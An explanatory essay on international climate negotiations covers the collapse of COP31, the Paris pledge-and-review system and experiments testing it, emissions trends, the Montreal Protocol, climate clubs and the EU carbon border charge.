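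One explanation for the collapse of the COP31 cover deal is that the draft was too weak. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. They argued that it was an inadequate response to a worsening crisis (allAfrica, *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*, 2026).

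Governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels. The Antalya draft recalled the Dubai agreement as a whole but did not mention fossil fuels. Inquisitr cites a New York Times report that a group of oil producers, led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia, had blocked any reference to them. If so, the countries that rejected the pact can be seen as refusing to let a few exporters weaken a promise that everyone had already made. Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) reports that some observers found hope in the collapse, on the view that no deal may be better than a bad one.

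Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries. They say that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it offered them too little on finance and did not deal with the European carbon tariff, but that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text explicitly mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels.

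The EU and its allies also wanted the pact to include a "roadmap" for that transition. Countries had failed to agree on the roadmap at the previous conference, and Brazil, the host, had launched it as a voluntary initiative. Chatterjee and Kung's sources report that one negotiator suggested a separate declaration by the hosts, so that the formal decision could cover only points everyone agreed on. Another accused rich countries of hypocrisy for making fossil fuel deals with developing countries during the conference.

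The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not. Fewer than 200 countries attended the talks, so at least 30 must be in both totals. This could easily happen because negotiating groups speak for members who disagree, and the small island states and the poorest countries were divided. Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed sources for the private negotiations, so that part of their account is less certain than their description of the public session.

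The two accounts agree on most of the important facts but differ over who owed whom a concession. The oil exporters were trying to take back a concession if the Dubai agreement was the starting point, but the EU was making a new demand if a decision should contain only what every country accepts at the time. Rich countries also had little to offer in exchange for stronger language on fossil fuels. Carbon Brief reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

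Free riding is a reasonable explanation for the rich countries' reluctance to pay, but the fight over fossil fuels looks much more like a struggle over the future value of oil and gas, especially since the pact would not have set a binding emissions limit for any country.

The conference still adopted several smaller decisions, including one on help for workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy. But negotiators could not agree on the programme for cutting emissions, on guidance for national pledges or on how the convention should make decisions. Under the draft rules, those items go on next year's agenda. Outside the formal talks, where no consensus was needed, around 80 countries endorsed a goal of getting 35 per cent of the energy that consumers use from electricity by 2035.

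## How does the Paris method of pledge and review work, and has it cut emissions?

Even a successful Antalya Pact would not have changed national emissions targets, because each government sets its own under the Paris Agreement. In this method, which negotiators call *pledge and review*, every country names a target and the others examine it, but they have no power to punish. Global emissions have grown about half as fast since 2015 as they did before, and projections of future warming have fallen. It is much less clear how much of this the treaty caused. In laboratory tests, review tends to raise what people promise more than what they do.

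### From Copenhagen to Paris

On the last night of the failing Copenhagen talks in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed among themselves on a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, which invited each country to set its own target. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, so under the consensus rule the conference could only "take note" of it. Countries that produced about 80 per cent of the world's emissions submitted targets or plans anyway.

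The accord avoided two obstacles that had badly weakened Kyoto. China and India had always refused targets that others set for them, but they were willing to announce their own. And an American president could announce a target without Senate approval. But the pledges fell far short of what the 2°C goal required, so governments agreed to negotiate again.

In 2013 negotiators asked every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution" before the Paris conference, and more than 180 had done so by the time it ended. Most of the targets were already public during the Paris talks, so negotiators argued over the rules for reporting and revising them rather than over each country's target, as they had at Kyoto.

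On the last day of the Paris talks, American lawyers noticed that, under the final draft, rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. This new legal duty might have needed the Senate's approval, and the Senate had opposed a Kyoto-style treaty in 1997. The organisers changed the word to "should" and treated the change as the correction of a typing mistake. The agreement came into force in less than a year, compared with more than seven years for Kyoto.

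### One turn of the cycle

Britain shows how the cycle is meant to work. In December 2020 its government pledged to cut emissions to at least 68 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, and the UN climate secretariat recorded it in a public registry.

Every two years, each country must publish an inventory of its emissions and enough information for others to track its progress. The first of these reports were due at the end of 2024. Experts from other countries then check whether the figures follow the common rules and suggest improvements, and the government answers questions from other governments. The experts are not allowed to judge whether the country's target is good enough.

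Every five years, governments also compare their combined progress with the temperature goals in a *global stocktake*. The first one ended in Dubai in 2023 with the call to transition away from fossil fuels. It did not assess countries individually, so a country that had fallen behind could agree that the world was doing too little without admitting its own shortfall.

Each country then makes a new pledge, which is supposed to be stronger than the last. Britain has pledged to cut its emissions by at least 81 per cent by 2035. The next stocktake is due in 2028 and the next round of pledges in 2030.

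Many countries have submitted their pledges late. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but only 60 parties, fewer than a third, had submitted one by the end of September, according to UN News (2025). A year later, about two thirds of countries had.

It is also hard to tell a strong pledge from a weak one, because countries may promise a cut in total emissions, a cut relative to a forecast, or a cut in emissions per unit of economic output. India, for example, promised to cut emissions per unit of output to 45 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. If its economy quadruples over those 25 years, it can keep that promise even if its emissions rise by 120 per cent. That may be a fair target for a poor country, but it is hard to compare with Britain's pledge to cut total emissions. This difficulty is one reason some economists would rather have governments negotiate a common carbon price.

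The Paris Agreement has no procedure for rejecting a pledge, so a country can weaken its target. Brazil's 2020 pledge kept its earlier percentage cut for 2030 but applied it to a higher estimate of 2005 emissions, which allowed Brazil to emit more than the earlier pledge had. A new government reversed this in 2023, under pressure that came largely from Brazilian politics and campaigners.

### What is legally binding

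The duties in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* differ a good deal in strength, depending mostly on the verbs used to state them.

| Duty | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | Binding ("shall") |
| Report emissions and progress | Binding ("shall") |
| Pursue domestic measures that aim to meet the pledge | Binding ("shall") |
| Make each pledge stronger than the last | Ambiguous ("will") |
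| For rich countries, set a target that covers the whole economy | Recommended ("should") |
| Meet the pledge | Not required |

The Paris Agreement obliges a government to try to meet its pledge, much as a doctor has a duty to treat a patient properly but not to cure them.

Under the Paris Agreement, a country that misses its pledge faces awkward questions but no penalty. The agreement's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case on its own initiative if a government fails to file a pledge or a report, but it may not consider the pledge's contents. The United States promised in 2015 to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. It cut them by roughly 20 per cent and faced no penalty. Kyoto's rules would, on paper, have required it to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent.

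The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, interpreted these duties more strictly in July 2025. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, had led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the court what international law requires of governments on climate change. The judges unanimously treated 1.5°C as the agreement's primary temperature goal and held that a country's pledge must reflect its "highest possible ambition", which limits the country's freedom to choose what it pledges (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025)). A government must also act with due diligence in carrying out its climate measures, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes in its commentary. On this view, a country that files a token pledge and ignores it breaks the law, even though the treaty sets no emissions target for that country.

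The court also went further than the treaty. It concluded that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations, according to Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) in *ICJ*. It held that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent serious harm to the climate, whether or not they belong to a climate treaty.

However, this was an advisory opinion, which is not binding as the court's judgments are, though it carries weight with other courts (United Nations University's *Delivering Climate Justice?*). The Oxford law professor Lavanya Rajamani argues that national discretion still dominates the court's reading, which may weaken its practical effect. That seems right, because a judge could apply the standard of "highest possible ambition" to an absurdly weak pledge but would find it very hard to use against an ordinary weak one. The opinion is likely to matter most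 in national courts, where campaigners can sue a government that must obey the national court's ruling.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

If the treaty cannot punish anyone, it has to work through reputation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, where 195 students in groups of five played a version of their game with an unknown threshold. Each player had five chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen worth €1 each. A group that gave 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer a catastrophe that cost every player €20. The risk fell steadily above 50 chips and reached zero at 100.

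As in the earlier game, each player gained by leaving the expensive chips to others, because giving a €1 chip above the first 50 returned 45 cents to the player who gave it and €2.25 to the group.

Players first proposed a group target, then pledged, and then gave chips in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. The grades did not affect earnings. The grading came after the pledges in one version, between the two stages of giving in another, and at the end in the third.

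Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most in the version with grades at the end, where groups gave about 69 chips, 19 per cent more than the 58 given without review. This lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time if review made no difference, so the result is on the border of statistical significance. In the other two versions, contributions were not significantly higher than without review, but with only about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit.

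Before anyone had given chips, players who pledged more got better grades. By the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution, because the others could see the broken promise. That reaction is reasonable, but a country that expects it from reviewers has a reason to promise less.

Review also did little to stop determined free riders. Only one of the 11 most successful groups included a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six groups that were certain to suffer the catastrophe averaged between one and two such players. The others cut their own contributions when they saw how little these players gave.

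*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from a different kind of review. Two players each had 12 units to keep or contribute, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both. In the basic game, players contributed 2.6 units on average. In the other versions, players made pledges and then voted on them. If both approved, the pledges took effect automatically, and if either refused, there was no deal. When players who refused kept their 12 units, average contributions rose to 5.5, counting failed deals as zero. In two versions where the value of no deal varied between players, contributions averaged 3.5 and 3.3. Payoffs in all three pledge versions were about 10 per cent higher than in the basic game.

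A player can punish a free rider by refusing to approve the pledges, and loses little by doing so. Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6. If both approve, the generous player ends up with 13.5 and the other with 19.5. If the generous player refuses, they end up with 1.5 less and the other with 7.5 less. People can therefore make a generous offer without much risk, because they can withdraw it if their partner pledges too little.

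The result also contradicts part of Harstad's model of pledge and review, in which the procedure raises contributions only when parties are unsure how badly the others want to avoid a failed deal. In the laboratory, pledge and review worked best without that uncertainty, probably because many people will cooperate as long as others do.

But Paris lacks both features that made this game work: a country that dislikes China's pledge can't cancel it and start again, and approval doesn't put a pledge into effect. The months before a treaty comes into force, when governments can still refuse to ratify, might be a better comparison. But with 195 parties instead of two, one country's refusal would have little effect.

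### Adding fines and rankings

In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) tested fines as a remedy with 371 participants from the National University of Singapore. Players in groups of three chose how much to produce over 18 rounds. The more the group produced, the more likely each member was to suffer a disaster and lose that round's income. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The group would do best at 19.2 units each, which would lower the risk to 33 per cent and raise average earnings by about a quarter.

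After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make agreements. Players pledged a limit on their own production, voted on the pledges, and then each decided whether to join. In some versions, members paid a fine for every unit above their pledge. In others, players also ranked each other, and the researchers had a tree planted in the winner's name.

| Version | Players who joined | Joiners who pledged less than their usual production | Pledges kept | Average production |
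|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Pledges only | 85% | 33% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and ranking | 89% | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges, fines and ranking | 67% | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

None of these agreements reduced production. Most players joined, and nearly all kept their pledges because most had promised nothing difficult. Fines made players slightly more likely to keep their pledges but gave them no reason to pledge lower limits. The researchers set the fine high enough to cut production to the best level if everyone joined and pledged properly, but players could avoid it by pledging a high limit or staying out, as Canada and Japan could under Kyoto.

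Adding a penalty to the Paris Agreement would probably not be enough. If countries still chose their own targets, a fine for missing them would fall mostly on countries that had set ambitious ones.

The rule that each pledge must be stronger than the last, often called the *ratchet*, may also backfire. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) had 368 students play a public goods game over five rounds. Each player started every round with 100 units. Without a ratchet, players contributed an average of 46 units in the first round and 11 in the last. With a ratchet, which barred them from contributing less than in the previous round, they started at 21 and rose to 36. Over the whole game, contributions averaged 31.5 units without the ratchet and 28.7 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players with the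 ratchet seem to have started low because they knew they could not lower their contributions later if others gave little.

The ratchet looks better if the last round matters most, and it might have come out ahead in a longer game. Splitting each round into five smaller decisions, with players seeing the results in between, clearly helped, nearly doubling average contributions to 59.5. Players could risk a little, see how the others responded, and risk a little more. This suggests that Paris might work better with shorter cycles, although governments would have less to show after 12 months than the students had after each decision, because closing a coal plant can take years.

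### Emissions and warming since Paris

UNEP provides the most complete record in its yearly report on the *emissions gap*, the difference between the emissions that pledges would produce and those that a temperature goal allows. Total greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). They have risen by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. Emissions were very slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, partly because there were fewer wildfires, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty.

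Emissions fell in 63 countries over the past decade and rose in 124. The increases totalled 7.2 billion tonnes, four times the decreases of 1.8 billion, according to UNEP's summary, which the climate news site Desdemona Despair (2026) reproduces.

By 2035, the new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent at best, but staying below 2°C requires a cut of 24 per cent, and the 1.5°C goal requires 45 per cent. Even on the 1.5°C path, warming would first reach 1.7 to 1.8°C. Bringing it back down would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly what the world now emits in eight years, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

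UNEP also estimates how much the world will warm by 2100.

| UNEP report | If countries carry out their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | about 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The figure of 2.6°C comes from *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* (Eco-Business). These numbers change for reasons that have little to do with new climate policy. About 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 came from changes in UNEP's methods, and UNEP warned that the American exit from Paris would cancel another 0.1°C (UNEP, *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages*, 2025). That left roughly 0.1°C for everything else. UNEP's director said the new plans had made barely any difference (Tandon and Keating, *UNEP*, 2025).

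The change since 2015 is larger, but its size depends on the starting point. According to a Reuters story in RenewEconomy, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming when governments signed the agreement. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), gives 3 to 3.5°C. The current-policy projection is 2.8°C, so the improvement is between 0.2 and 1.2°C. PBL also reports that the G20, a group of the largest economies, is not on track to meet its 2030 pledges, so the lower row of projections, which assumes that countries fully meet their pledges, is less reliable than the row for current policies.

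### How much of the slowdown did Paris cause?

Almost every country joined Paris, so economists cannot compare members with non-members, as they could compare countries with and without Kyoto targets. Barrett and Dannenberg warned in 2016 that nobody would ever be able to observe what emissions would have been without the Paris agreement.

If emissions had kept growing at their long-term average of 1.7 per cent a year after 2015, they would, by a rough calculation, have reached almost 64 billion tonnes in 2025, about 5.4 billion more than the actual total. Not all of that difference is due to the treaty. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had nearly stopped growing between 2014 and 2016, before any Paris pledge could have had much effect. The long-term average also includes China's industrial boom of the 2000s, which could not have continued indefinitely.

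Cheap solar and wind power is the strongest rival explanation. UNEP notes that both have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. The price of solar panels had already fallen by roughly 80 per cent between 2009 and 2015. Cheap panels may have helped to produce the agreement, since governments more readily promise to build solar power when it is becoming the cheapest option.

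The causes also overlap. Suppose India builds a solar farm because panels are cheap, pays for the grid connection under a national energy programme, and counts the farm towards its pledge. An analyst could credit the same tonnes to technology, national policy or the treaty. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but a country might have adopted those policies without the treaty.

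Still, the treaty has plausibly had some effects. It includes the goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of this century, and from 2019 Britain, the European Union, Japan, China and many others adopted net-zero targets, which few governments had considered before Paris. Melnick also found that countries strengthened their pledges when their trading partners had made stronger ones, which suggests that publishing pledges side by side has some influence. UNEP believes that the agreement played a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). However, UNEP is not a neutral judge of a UN treaty, and the projections may have fallen for other reasons.

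The Paris Agreement has probably sped up a change that was already under way, but nobody has measured the effect well. The evidence is too weak to show either that the treaty succeeded or, as is often claimed, that voluntary pledges achieved nothing.

### The American exit

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first exit in 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, because a country cannot give notice during its first three years as a member and must wait another year after giving it. The country rejoined under Joe Biden within months. Trump gave notice again on returning to office in January 2025, and the second exit took effect in January 2026. That exit also ended the pledge Biden's government had made to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from the 2005 level by 2035.

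The exit put the United States alongside Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never ratified the agreement. No other country followed during the year between Trump's notice and the exit. Argentina had come closest, recalling its negotiators from the Baku conference in 2024 while its government considered leaving. Most governments went on to submit new pledges even though the world's second-largest emitter had left. This is evidence against the idea that countries cooperate only while others do, but staying in requires very little when a government can choose its own target and miss it without a penalty.

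In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. No government had ever left the convention. Leaving takes a year from formal notice. Biden needed only a signature and 30 days to rejoin Paris in 2021, but a future president might first have to bring the country back into the convention, because only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a return would need another vote.

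## Could the same governments have succeeded with a different treaty?

The United States left the Paris Agreement twice without penalty, but leaving the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, would have been expensive. Largely the same governments negotiated that treaty in 1987, ten years before Kyoto, and it has almost eliminated the chemicals it was written to control. Some scholars credit its design, which climate negotiators could have copied, while others think ozone was an easier problem.

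### How the Montreal Protocol works

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges, spray cans and foam, would destroy this ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

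Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members or import products from them that contain CFCs, such as fridges. A country that stayed out therefore lost both suppliers and customers. The treaty took effect only once countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so early members did not cut themselves off from most of the market.

Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got an extra ten years to meet each target. In 1990 rich countries also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' added costs of switching, such as refitting a fridge factory. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

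A two-thirds majority of members can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new dates bind every member without another round of ratification. In practice members have agreed by consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others can outvote it, which cannot happen at a climate conference. In 1990 members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996.

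Every member of the United Nations had joined the ozone treaty by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The UN's scientific ozone panel estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that, by 2010, the treaty would be preventing at least five times as much warming pollution each year as Kyoto's first targets were meant to prevent.

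Compliance has not been perfect. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, so other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and donors paid to close its factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

### The case for design

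Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits changed the game countries were playing. His ten-country model, in which only three countries join a treaty, shows how this can happen. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, and each country loses 4 units for every country it stops trading with. The table shows a country's gain from joining, given how many others have already joined.

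| Other countries already in | Gain from joining, no trade limits | Gain from joining, with trade limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −36 |
| 5 | −7.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | −12 | 0 |
| 7 | −17.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | −31.5 | 4.5 |

Joining becomes less attractive as the treaty grows without trade limits, but more attractive with them. Under these limits, once seven countries have joined, the rest do best to join too. There is still a bad equilibrium in which nobody joins, but countries can avoid the risk of going first if the treaty takes effect only when enough of them have ratified it.

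Carrying out the threat also hurts members, since each loses 4 units in the model when it stops trading with a country that leaves. The threat to ban CFC trade was still credible because the ban protected members' own manufacturers and kept production from moving abroad. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods and had been expanding its own CFC production, joined in 1992. Studies of the treaty often cite it as a country that joined because of the trade limits.

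### The case for an easier problem

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) and put more weight on what the United States stood to gain. The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto figures from Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
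| The same CFC cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

Most of the ozone benefits were skin cancer deaths avoided over nearly two centuries, which are hard to value reliably. But even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. On these figures, the most important country in the talks had little reason to free ride.

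The CFC industry was also small. One American company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply about 80 per cent of the world's energy, and a coal company has no comparable replacement to sell.

The substitutes were partly a result of regulation, though. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s because customers had no reason to pay more for them. In 1986 it told the American government that it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. In 1985 the problem would have looked harder than it does now.

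American self-interest also can't explain why India and China joined. They used few CFCs in 1987, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon be buying fridges. Judging by the EPA's figures, the United States would have lost more than half of its benefits if the rest of the world had done nothing. The favorable economics probably explain why rich countries began, but the trade limits, the fund and the extra time explain much better why poorer countries followed.

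Barrett's explanation implies that a climate treaty needs penalties for countries that stay out, although he doubts that Montreal's trade limits would transfer easily, because making almost any product releases some carbon dioxide. Sunstein's explanation implies that penalties alone would not have been enough, since the United States would have had to accept a bad bargain under threat. But since his Kyoto figures were produced, solar power has become cheap and economists' estimates of climate damage have risen a great deal, so the bargain looks better now than it did in 1997.

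### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's 2015 proposal for a climate club comes closest to a Montreal Protocol for carbon. Members would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. At a tariff of 3 per cent, a non-member that sells members $200 billion of goods a year would face up to $6 billion in duties. It would do better to join if adopting the carbon price cost it less than the tariff.

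Nordhaus simulated such a club with 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough for nearly all of them to join, and at $50 a tariff of about 5 per cent was enough. At $100, no tariff in that range brought in every region. The club can therefore support a moderate carbon price much more easily than a high one.

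He chose a flat tariff over a charge on the carbon in each product because most emissions come from things that countries don't trade much, such as electricity and driving. A carbon charge at the border would miss these emissions and put too little pressure on outsiders. A flat tariff also suits the members, because a large importer can push some of the cost of a small tariff onto foreign sellers. This makes the threat more believable, as long as nobody retaliates.

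Retaliation is the obvious danger. In 2012 the European Union tried to make foreign airlines buy permits for flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for European aircraft, Congress passed a law to shield American airlines, and the EU suspended the rule for long-distance flights within the year. A club that began with Europe alone would be vulnerable to retaliation, while one that also included the United States and China would have little to fear from it.

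World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also limit tariffs and generally forbid members to treat one trading partner worse than another. They allow exceptions for environmental protection, but a flat tariff would tax solar panels at the same rate as steel, which would be hard to defend as an environmental measure. Nordhaus accepted that governments would need to change trade law.

Poorer countries complain instead that a climate club would make them pay the same carbon price as countries that grew rich on coal, or lose sales. Under the Montreal Protocol, a similar objection was met with money and more time to comply. A climate club could offer both, but it would need far more than Montreal's $4 billion, and rich countries met their last big climate finance promise two years late.

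### Europe's charge at the border

The European Union now runs a limited version of the idea, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It is meant to ensure that foreign producers "face the same carbon costs as EU producers", according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. Since January 2026, imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have carried a charge for the emissions from making them.

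European steelmakers still receive most of their permits free, so importers get a matching allowance. EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the allowance as a benchmark for the product multiplied by a factor, which is 97.5 per cent in 2026. If producing a tonne of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, the allowance is 1.365 tonnes and the importer pays for the other 0.635. The importer would owe about €48 at the first-quarter price of €75.36 a tonne, reported in S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026). The allowance is due to disappear by 2034, when the importer would owe about €151 for the same steel at the same price.

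Importers have not yet paid these bills. They will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports on 1 February 2027, according to Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. They must hand over the certificates by 30 September 2027 or pay a penalty of €100 a tonne, according to Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*. It is therefore too early to know whether the charge has cut emissions anywhere.

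The pressure on China will probably be mild. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder 2026), a report for the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that the charge on Chinese goods will come to about €1.4 billion a year once it is fully phased in. The EU bought more than €500 billion of goods from China in 2024, so a flat 3 per cent tariff would have raised more than ten times as much.

Chinese companies could also avoid most of the charge without cutting emissions. The flat steel that China sends to the EU under the scheme is only 0.8 per cent of what it makes. Neder estimates that if China sent Europe its cleanest products and used the rest elsewhere, the bill would fall to about €300 million. The exporters would still come out €147 million ahead, because the scheme is expected to raise prices in Europe.

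The charge may do more by changing what governments do at home. Importers can deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad, so a country that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey has the second-largest tonnage of covered exports to the EU, according to Oral (2026) in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*. Turkey has set up an emissions trading system, and the EU's new rules on deductions explicitly include it, according to Haas (2026) in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. A club is meant to grow this way, although Turkey has other reasons to align its laws with Europe's. China also has a carbon market, but Neder expects very small deductions because Chinese firms receive so many free permits.

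Other governments have fought the charge. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it unilaterally, according to Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and the dispute resurfaced at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. By November 2026, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) was warning that the conflict could worsen. Small Indian steel exporters face extra costs and weaker European demand, according to Das's *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (2026). Unlike the ozone treaty, the charge has no dedicated fund to help such firms become cleaner, and the revenue stays in Europe.

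Russia challenged the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) at the WTO, which on 25 September 2026 set up a panel to hear the case (Garg 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). Thailand and 17 other countries and economies reserved the right to take part as third parties (bangkokbiznews 2026, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*). EU lawmakers maintain that the charge complies with trade law, but experts told Law360 that treating all traders equally is tricky in practice (*EU Must Walk Tightrope With Carbon Tax Under WTO Rules*). The panel's ruling may not settle the dispute, because the losing side could appeal to a WTO appeals body that stopped working in 2019.

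The United States instead used its bargaining power in trade talks. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU promised to seek more flexibility in how it applies the charge to American companies.

The EU has not retreated on its carbon border levy as it did over airlines. On 1 December 2026 its lawmakers provisionally agreed to extend the levy to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from 2028. This would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year (Silva, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, 2026). But they also agreed on a procedure for temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026), and governments and companies can lobby for these exemptions.

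### Negotiating one number

Even without penalties, negotiators might get further by bargaining over a single minimum carbon price for all countries instead of a separate target for each.

Suppose four players can contribute to a common project, and each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each of them. A player who raises an individual pledge by one unit loses 0.6. If the pledge is a common minimum, raising it by one unit makes each player contribute 1 more and receive 1.6 more, a gain of 0.6. A selfish player then has a reason to propose a high minimum, provided the others do too.

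In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this in Munich with groups of four players who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. Players could stay out of the talks. Under the common minimum, the lowest proposal applied to everyone who took part, so nobody had to give more than they had proposed. The figures are players' contributions as a share of the best amount for the group.

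| What players negotiated | Agreements enforced | Agreements not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges, as under Paris | 45% | 34% |
| A separate amount for each player, as attempted at Kyoto | 48% | 34% |
| One common minimum | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum worked better without enforcement than individual pledges did with it. It did not discourage players from joining the talks, since about four in five joined, nearly the same share as under individual pledges. The separate amounts failed mainly because players could not agree on who should give what, and only 43 per cent of those talks produced a deal. When all four players were identical, that difficulty disappeared and the separate amounts did as well as the common minimum. This fits the view that disputes over who pays cause gridlock even among people who want a deal.

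The weakness of a common minimum among almost 200 countries is that one of them, such as Saudi Arabia, could propose a price of zero, which would then apply to everyone. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a club of large economies, which raises the question of penalties again.

In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) tried a more realistic version with 120 students at six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland. Each conference had two committees in which students represented the same ten parties, including China, the United States and Saudi Arabia. One committee negotiated a global goal and individual pledges, and the other negotiated a uniform carbon price.

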